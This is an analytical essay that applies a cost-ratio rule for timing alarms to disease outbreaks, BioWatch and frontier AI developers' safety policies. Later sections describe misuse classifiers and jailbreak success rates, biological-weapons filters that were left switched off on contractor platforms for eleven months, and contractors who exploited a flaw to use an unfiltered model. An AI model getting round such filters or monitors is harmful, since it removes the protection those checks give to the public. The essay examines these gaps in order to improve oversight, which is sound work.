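If a dangerous capability is likely to arrive sooner or later, the developer mainly has to decide when to bring in safeguards. Let P be the probability that its models have already crossed the danger level. If they have, waiting another month costs L. If they have not, acting now costs E, the price of a month of unnecessary safeguards. By the same reasoning as before, the developer should act when:

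P > E / (E + L)

If acting a month late is nine times as bad as acting a month early, the developer should act when the chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold reaches 10%. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must choose how many newspapers to stock when an unsold paper and a lost sale cost different amounts.

The table applies the rule to an invented forecast. The developer's best guess is that the crossing will come in 12 months, with a bell-shaped distribution around that date and a standard deviation of four months.

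| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Act when the chance of having crossed reaches | Date for working safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Month 12 |
| 3 times | 25% | Month 9.3 |
| 9 times | 10% | Month 6.9 |
| 99 times | 1% | Month 2.7 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Already overdue |

If the safeguards take three months to build, the developer in the third row has to start just before month 4. A less certain forecast also brings the date forward. If the standard deviation were eight months, the date in that row would move from month 6.9 to month 1.7, even with the same best guess of 12 months.

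The rule assumes that every month of delay does the same harm. If more people start using the model each month, a long delay does more harm than the rule accounts for, and the developer should act sooner.

### Why the cost ratio is disputed

Karnofsky looked for tripwires where the damage might exceed $100 billion. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million in lost sales and unnecessary work. The cost of a miss depends on how likely an unprotected dangerous model is to lead to a disaster and how bad the disaster would be.

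| Chance of a disaster | Loss | Expected cost of a miss | Act when the probability passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million | 91% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 9% |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 0.1% |

No record of such disasters exists from which to estimate the values in the first two columns, so informed people can disagree about them by factors of a hundred. A developer that accepted the first row would act only when it was nearly certain, while one that accepted the last would act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

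When the possible loss is very large, almost any precaution seems worthwhile. A committee that reviewed the World Health Organization's handling of the 2009 influenza pandemic recommended 15 improvements and a contingency fund of at least $100 million. AFP's *No evidence WHO in cahoots with vaccine makers* (2011) quotes the committee's argument that none of them "is more expensive than the cost of doing nothing". But the world would pay for the precautions even if no other emergency came, while doing nothing would cause harm only if one did. Precautions can also cause very large losses. If a withheld model would have sped up medical research, the delay could lead to deaths, and their number is just as hard to estimate.

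Even people who agree on the total costs may disagree about the threshold, because the costs fall on different people. In the second row, society should act at 9%. A company that paid the whole $100 million for a false alarm but expected to pay only a tenth of the cost of a disaster would wait for 50%.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In February 1976 American laboratories found a flu virus similar to that of 1918 in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 of them. Sencer and Millar (2006), who both helped lead the CDC's response, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. In March the CDC proposed vaccinating the whole population, arguing in a memo to the health secretary that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

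This is the cost-ratio argument without an estimate of how likely a pandemic was. The CDC's advisers had called one a possibility, which could mean 1% or 40%. If vaccination would have prevented $5 billion of harm in a pandemic (a figure invented for illustration), the $137 million budget was justified at any probability above about 3%. So the decision may have been sensible even though the pandemic never came.

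However, although the government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, it could have decided later whether to give it to people. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs. They had just finished the next season's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine without giving it to anyone. A false alarm would then have wasted money but would not have exposed millions of people to side effects.

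The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases.

Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December without being sure that the vaccine was to blame. The cost-ratio rule supports their decision. Swine flu was not spreading, so stopping would do very little harm, and even a small chance that the vaccine was harmful was enough to justify it. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the same risk.

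A new health secretary dismissed Sencer, the CDC's director, in February 1977. Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and called the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". But a cost that nobody can estimate cannot help set a threshold, because it would justify mass vaccination after every unusual infection. In 1974 and 1975, doctors found two instances of people catching swine flu after close contact with pigs, and the government reasonably did not respond by vaccinating the country.

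### A mild pandemic and a late alarm

In 2009 the alarm was correct, but many people considered the response excessive. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2010), WHO raised its alert for a new H1N1 flu from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. It declared a pandemic in June. CHEManager's *No Proof Of Drug Industry Sway On WHO In Pandemic* reports that when WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, it acknowledged that the outbreak had been much less severe than feared.

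The phases described how widely the virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Governments had to decide how much vaccine to buy before they knew how severe the disease was. France ordered 94 million doses, expecting each person to need two, and cancelled 50 million in January 2010.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained that WHO's pandemic response had wasted public money, distorted priorities and caused unjustified fear. It endorsed this criticism by 60 votes to 1, according to CIDRAP News' *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010). WHO's review committee found no evidence of malfeasance. But according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*, it did find that WHO had struggled to describe the pandemic's severity and to clear up confusion about what "pandemic" meant.

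Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2012 that the 2009 H1N1 flu virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, roughly 15 times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths.

Five years after the H1N1 alarm, WHO was late in raising one for Ebola. Guinea confirmed an outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The Associated Press obtained internal documents showing that senior WHO staff had discussed declaring an emergency in June, but worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

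Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2015 that extra treatment beds prevented about 56,600 infections in Sierra Leone, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented about 12,500 more. An earlier declaration might not have brought the beds a full month sooner, but the timing rule requires this kind of figure, which an agency could weigh against the cost of keeping the same beds empty for a month.

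### BioWatch

The US government began operating BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks. Its samplers draw air through filters, which technicians collect and laboratories test for the DNA of a few dangerous organisms. By 2015 it had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them caused by an attack. If the program had cost as much every year as it did in 2015, it would have spent about $7 million per alarm, not counting the time of the local officials who investigated.

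False alarms were extremely rare per test. In 2012 the chief medical officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran the programme, counted 37 detections in 7 million tests. *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that the officer did not consider these false alarms, because the organisms had really been in the air, and compared BioWatch to a smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast. But none of the detections came from an attack, so they were all false alarms to the officials who had to decide whether to evacuate a stadium.

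Most of the alarms came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, also called rabbit fever. Before BioWatch, nobody had studied how common these relatives were. The Los Angeles Times article *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reported that the Pentagon had set up a group of scientists to measure the natural background, but the administration disbanded it in the rush to deploy the system. In 2011 and 2012 DHS adopted stricter criteria and more specific tests, and after the last change there were no alarms through the end of 2014. GAO thought the changes might explain this but did not test it. GAO also found that DHS had no reliable information on how well the system could detect a real attack, so nobody could tell how much the stricter criteria had reduced its sensitivity.

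How long officials should wait for confirmation also depends on the harm that a missed alarm or a false alarm would do. In February 2002 a forerunner of BioWatch detected anthrax at Salt Lake City airport during the Winter Olympics, and four repeat tests were also positive. Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, waited a few hours for a final round of tests, which came back negative. Closing the airport would have disrupted the Olympics and perhaps air travel across the country, so a short wait was worth the risk.

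In September 2005, CDC scientists took six days to start alerting hospitals after samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington picked up signs of tularemia. Antibiotics work well against tularemia if given promptly, and many of the Mall's visitors had already gone home. Nobody fell ill, but in a real attack the delay could have been fatal, and telling doctors what to look for would have cost far less than closing the Mall.

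### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

As of 2012, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ned Calonge, Colorado's former chief medical officer, said of the system, "The only times it goes off, it's wrong." CDC officials told White House aides that they would not send medicine until further samples had confirmed an attack.

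Such distrust makes an alarm system less likely to be worth its cost. Suppose that acting on an early warning of an attack would prevent $10 billion of harm. BioWatch costs $87 million a year, so it would pay for itself if the chance of an attack it could detect were above 0.87% a year. If officials would act on only one real alarm in ten, the chance would have to be above 8.7%.

But the BioWatch record can't show how much of the caution came from earlier false alarms. Officials also checked hospitals for unusual cases and found none, which was a good reason to wait even if they trusted the system. Some officials thought the alarms had helped. Paul Biedrzycki, a health official in Milwaukee, said they had exposed gaps and improved the city's procedures.

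Research on other warnings gives mixed results:

- **Tornadoes.** Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.
- **Hospital monitors.** Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action.
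- **Hurricanes.** Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people evacuated.

People may be more forgiving of false alarms when warnings are rare and it is clear why the forecast was uncertain. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. Reducing false alarms made them only slightly more likely to follow the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing as well helped more.

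The evidence is weaker for flu vaccination. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats the view that the 1976 campaign caused "an enduring public backlash". Testing this would require comparing vaccination rates before and after the campaign, and accounting for other events that changed people's trust in government during the 1970s.

The cost-ratio rule can account for lost trust by including it in F, the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as the direct cost of a false alarm, so the threshold is 1%. If each false alarm also made a proper response to the next real event one percentage point less likely, its total cost would roughly double and the threshold would rise to about 2%. With a ten-point reduction, the threshold would rise to about 10%. Because this added cost grows with the cost of a miss, an agency should do more to protect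 its credibility when a miss would be worse.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that had reached this threshold and for any model that Anthropic could not show was sufficiently far below it.

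Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare the safeguards for its next frontier model regardless, because it wanted them ready before they were essential and expected to need practice running them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic did not consider it close to the threshold, so the company was not raising an alarm for every new model.

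OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites, run code and carry out research in many steps. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later made the same decision for GPT-5's reasoning model.

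Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3. This is some evidence of improvement, but with only ten questions, a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about one time in 20.

Neither company gave a probability that its model was past the threshold, but both acted on doubt. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it sees a 5% chance of danger is behaving as if a miss were at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a modest assumption when the danger is a biological weapon.

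By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that several later models could give roughly the kind of help that ASL-3 was designed to prevent. So if Opus 4 was below the threshold, its safeguards were early, and the timing rule is the better way to judge the decision to apply them.

### What the safeguards cost, and who pays

Anthropic's main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's protections from 86% to 4.4%. By January 2026, Anthropic had a version that increased computation by about 1% and wrongly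 refused about 0.05% of requests.

Cheaper safeguards justify earlier alarms because they make a false alarm less costly. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of a dangerous capability reaches 10%. If the cost of a false alarm then falls to a tenth and the cost of a miss stays the same, that threshold falls to about 1%.

However, an average rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Anthropic's classifiers at first targeted only biological weapons, so most of the wrong refusals probably went to people asking about biology. If legitimate biology questions made up 1% of requests and accounted for all the wrong refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the model refused one in 20 of them, and a rate of 0.38% would mean more than one in three. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted and already has a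 relationship with, which helps large laboratories more than students or independent researchers.

OpenAI's safeguards have similar drawbacks. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent refuses requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and that other systems flag suspicious requests for experts to review. Users lose some legitimate answers, and OpenAI pays the reviewers.

The other costs are harder to measure. ASL-3 involved more than 100 security controls against the theft of model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. These slow down Anthropic's staff, but the company has not published an estimate of how much. Neither company has reported how long the safeguards delayed its release. Anthropic probably reduced any delay by starting to prepare after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it had finished testing Opus 4.

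If a developer acts too late, the victims may be people who never used its models. They cannot choose a more careful developer, so competition for customers gives companies little reason to protect them.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Supporters of early action argue that conclusive evidence may come only after someone has used a model to cause harm. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as high-risk without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

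Sceptics reply that rules made before anyone understands the threat may protect against the wrong thing. DHS had BioWatch running within 80 days of the president's announcement, and 12 years later GAO found that DHS still didn't know what kinds of attack the system could detect. An AI developer could similarly spend money on a filter for a danger that never materialises, while the real one appears elsewhere. Supporters answer that developers learn how to protect a model partly by doing it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for acting early, and the later drop in wrong refusals and computing costs supports it. But a developer can get some of that experience more cheaply by trying a safeguard on a small share of its traffic, just as the government in 1976 could have made the vaccine without giving it to everyone.

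Sceptics also worry that false alarms damage credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had mocked the warning, and some still cite it when a company describes a new model as dangerous. But OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment, and a nine-month delay to one model would have been a minor loss if the fear had been justified. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that a developer could protect its credibility by publishing a probability. People who hear that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous have less reason to feel misled when it turns out to be safe.

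A premature safeguard does the most damage if nobody removes it. Anthropic said it might lift the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. BioWatch, by contrast, is still running. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* offers $35 million for operations across more than 30 metropolitan areas. A developer that acts on a 10% chance of danger should expect to be wrong nine times out of ten, so it should set a date by which it will either confirm the danger or withdraw the safeguard.

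## From alarm to response

Health agencies usually respond in stages and rarely base their whole response on one alarm. They tend to take steps that require few resources when the evidence is weak, and more demanding steps only when it is stronger.

### Two thresholds for meningitis

Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord, causes dry-season epidemics across a belt of Africa from Senegal to Ethiopia. In 2014 WHO set two thresholds for health districts there.

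| District population | Alert threshold | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 3 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week | 10 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week |
| Under 30,000 | 2 cases in a week, or more than in a normal year | 5 cases in a week, or a doubling over three weeks |

Small districts need their own rule because a single case in a town of 5,000 is already a rate of 20 per 100,000.

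A district of 60,000 people reaches the alert threshold with two cases in a week. Health workers then take samples of spinal fluid so a laboratory can identify the bacterium, and officials check their stocks of antibiotics. The district reaches the epidemic threshold with six cases in a week. If the laboratory has found a strain that a vaccine covers, officials should start mass vaccination within four weeks. The alert therefore gives them time to find out which vaccine they need and whether the threat is real.

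The older thresholds were 5 and 15 cases per 100,000, with an epidemic threshold of 10 for districts at special risk. WHO reviewed them after a new vaccine had nearly eliminated the strain behind the largest epidemics. For that review, Caroline Trotter and colleagues analysed surveillance data from 2002 to 2013 and published their results in *Vaccine* in 2015. A threshold of 10 predicted epidemics well. Lowering it further would have prevented more cases, but vaccinating faster would have prevented even more. Starting vaccination within four weeks of crossing the threshold would have raised the number of cases prevented per epidemic from about 17 to about 54.

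Anthropic briefly had something like an alert threshold. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards would no longer be required automatically.

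### Confirming a positive result

A developer can also take minor measures after one positive test and reserve major ones for when a second test is also positive. Suppose the first test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the second has 80% and 90%. If the errors are independent and the developer requires both tests to be positive, the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A harmless model triggers both tests 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time, so the combined specificity is 99.5%.

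The table applies this to 2,000 models, of which 100 are past the danger level.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test negative | 10 | 1,805 | 0.6% |
| First positive, second negative | 18 | 85.5 | 17% |
| Both positive | 72 | 9.5 | 88% |

A mixed result, shown in the middle row, should not be read as an all-clear. A model with one positive and one negative result is still more than three times as likely to be dangerous as it was before any testing. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%, so here it should keep the safeguards on and test again.

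Blood banks treat HIV results in a similar way. They discard a donation if it screens positive, but confirm the result with a different kind of test before telling the donor they are infected. A developer could likewise restrict access to a model after the first positive result, and wait for a different kind of test to confirm it before committing to months of security work.

### Declaring an international emergency

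The international alarm for disease has had only one level for most of its history. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that countries revised in 2005, WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, and the affected country can state its view, but neither has a veto. In July 2022 the committee on mpox split nine to six against declaring an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

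An emergency declaration lets WHO's director-general issue formal recommendations, which countries can ignore. It mainly attracts money and attention, but it can also prompt governments to close their borders. Because one decision can have all these effects, experts may hesitate to recommend it. The committee on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo advised against declaring an emergency at three meetings before recommending it in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. On 23 January 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus was divided. It criticised the "restrictive binary nature" of the choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

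Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a level called a "pandemic emergency" for a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring a faster, better coordinated international response. The director-general can also declare one when there is only a high risk of such spread, overload and disruption, so the declaration can still warn countries before these happen.

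This level is above the existing emergency level, whereas the committee had asked for one below it. It may help distinguish a global catastrophe from a serious regional outbreak, but it does not make the first alarm easier to raise.

### The incentive to conceal

An outbreak alarm also depends on governments, which may harm their own countries by raising it. When India reported plague in the city of Surat in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and blocked Indian goods. About 50 people died, and estimates of the economic loss reached nearly $2 billion. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

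Other governments have hidden outbreaks. In April 2003 Beijing admitted to 339 cases of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, after reporting 37. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had told journalists that hospitals were treating far more patients than the government had reported.

Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country B in lost trade. If it stays silent, others find out with probability q, and it then loses B plus an extra penalty P for the concealment. Reporting is cheaper when:

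P > B × (1 − q) / q

If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to be four times the lost trade, but at 80% it only has to be a quarter of the lost trade. Better independent detection can therefore greatly reduce the penalty needed. The 2005 regulations require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a serious event, but they also let WHO use unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. Compensating countries for lost trade would also help by reducing B.

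AI developers face a similar temptation. A developer that must pause or pay for costly safeguards once its model crosses a capability threshold has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for changing its policy. A developer's employees, customers and outside testers can serve the same role as WHO's unofficial sources, but only if they can see the evidence and are free to speak.

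### Three developers' policies

The table compares published policies from three developers. Google DeepMind has since added the lower tier of risks to its framework.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | "High" and "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Four thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
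| Early warning | Automated tests, then deeper expert studies | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | No fixed tests; a risk report every three to six months |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Internal safety and compliance councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What follows | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | A response plan, and a review of the safety case before general release | Planned safeguards for each threshold; delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

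Anthropic specified its tests in advance until 2024. It stopped because it thought that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve their methods. These are reasonable grounds for changing tests, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company should have raised an alarm.

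In all three companies, insiders run or commission the tests, judge the results and decide on the response. By contrast, a country with an outbreak does not decide whether it is a global emergency. Anthropic's rules do require more people to be involved when the risks are greater. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, must both approve going ahead if the company justifies it largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

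Outside review has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's. They should be able to find problems that a report leaves out.

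### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3 separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological weapons, from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The industry recommendations now include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves.

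When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides the argument that a careful developer could fall behind reckless ones. The first was about measurement. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity." They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Slower studies did not resolve the uncertainty, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but it was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

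The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. The third was that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, where competitive pressure would be greatest.

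Critics think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old commitments, and that abandoning them will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with dropping it, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for having made the promise.

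The old promise made an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Mowshowitz points out that the company is now prepared to reach a threshold first, which goes well beyond responding to another developer's recklessness.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger because it was costly, and they doubted that a report describing an unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without copying Anthropic's new reports. They came to prefer the change because they already thought a pause unlikely, and because leaving the old promise in place would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk. They thought it better for the company to state honestly what it would do.

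Two later events give some idea of how the new policy works. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked one of the company's public goals as complete, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

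On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in general release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay in training. This difference matters because delaying only the release leaves the risks of theft and internal use in place.

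Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay may not qualify, but it shows that the company will sometimes delay without a binding rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to slow it instead. A voluntary delay protects people from one model, but competitors cannot plan for it as they could if a rule set out in advance what would cause a delay.

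Critics also object to changes in the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but places them below the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. Mowshowitz would let developers relax a threshold on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross it.

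### What the law adds

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now turn parts of these voluntary policies into duties for the largest developers.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report on each new frontier model, and regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
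| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework and model reports, sent to the European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither state decides which capability is too dangerous or which test score should raise an alarm. The European code goes further by asking developers to define their own levels of risk and say which they consider acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way of complying with the Act. The Commission can also demand information and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

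California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own published framework. If admitting to a dangerous model would cost a developer $100 million, the formula for concealment implies that a $1 million fine alone would make honesty cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the penalty, and the law's whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery. But enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to make them vague. Anthropic handles its legal duties in documents separate from its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in the policy does not necessarily break the law.

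### A safeguard that was not running

A response can fail even when the alarm was right and the response was well chosen. Anthropic introduced its biological weapons filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms that contractors used to rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that would have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker.

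The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious requests. Zero reporting solves this problem for clinics. If Anthropic had counted the exchanges its filters checked on each platform, a count of zero on a platform handling about 400,000 exchanges a day would have stood out immediately.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the others came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but how much depends on the search's sensitivity. Anthropic could measure that by hiding known dangerous conversations among the ordinary ones and counting how many the search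 found.

The company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because its first report had not considered these platforms. It also concluded that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought. That conclusion was right, because a safeguard failing unnoticed for 11 months is evidence that the monitoring was inadequate too.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of those models was among Anthropic's most capable, and it ran without the blocking filters for about two weeks. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it from an outsider, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, so faster detection would have saved far more time than a faster response.

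Health agencies check their responses too. After a mass vaccination campaign, surveyors visit a sample of homes to find out how many people received the vaccine, because the number of doses sent out may not reveal villages the teams missed. A developer could similarly test every route to its models, including those that only staff and contractors use, by regularly sending harmless requests that its filters should block. If a request got through, the developer would know about the gap that day.

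## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its capability threshold for AI-accelerated research. This threshold concerns the company's own work, not how customers might use its models. Anthropic warns in its policy that if AI speeds up AI research enough, all the other dangers the policy covers could develop very quickly. That would leave less time to prepare for them.

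### The rule

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which is what Anthropic declared in November. It has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
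- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Using the fastest past rate keeps ordinary progress from looking dramatic in comparison with a slow period.

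Doubling means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a baseline year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the company meets the condition if its effective compute grows 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3). According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In this example, it would fall well short of doing so.

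### How the wording changed

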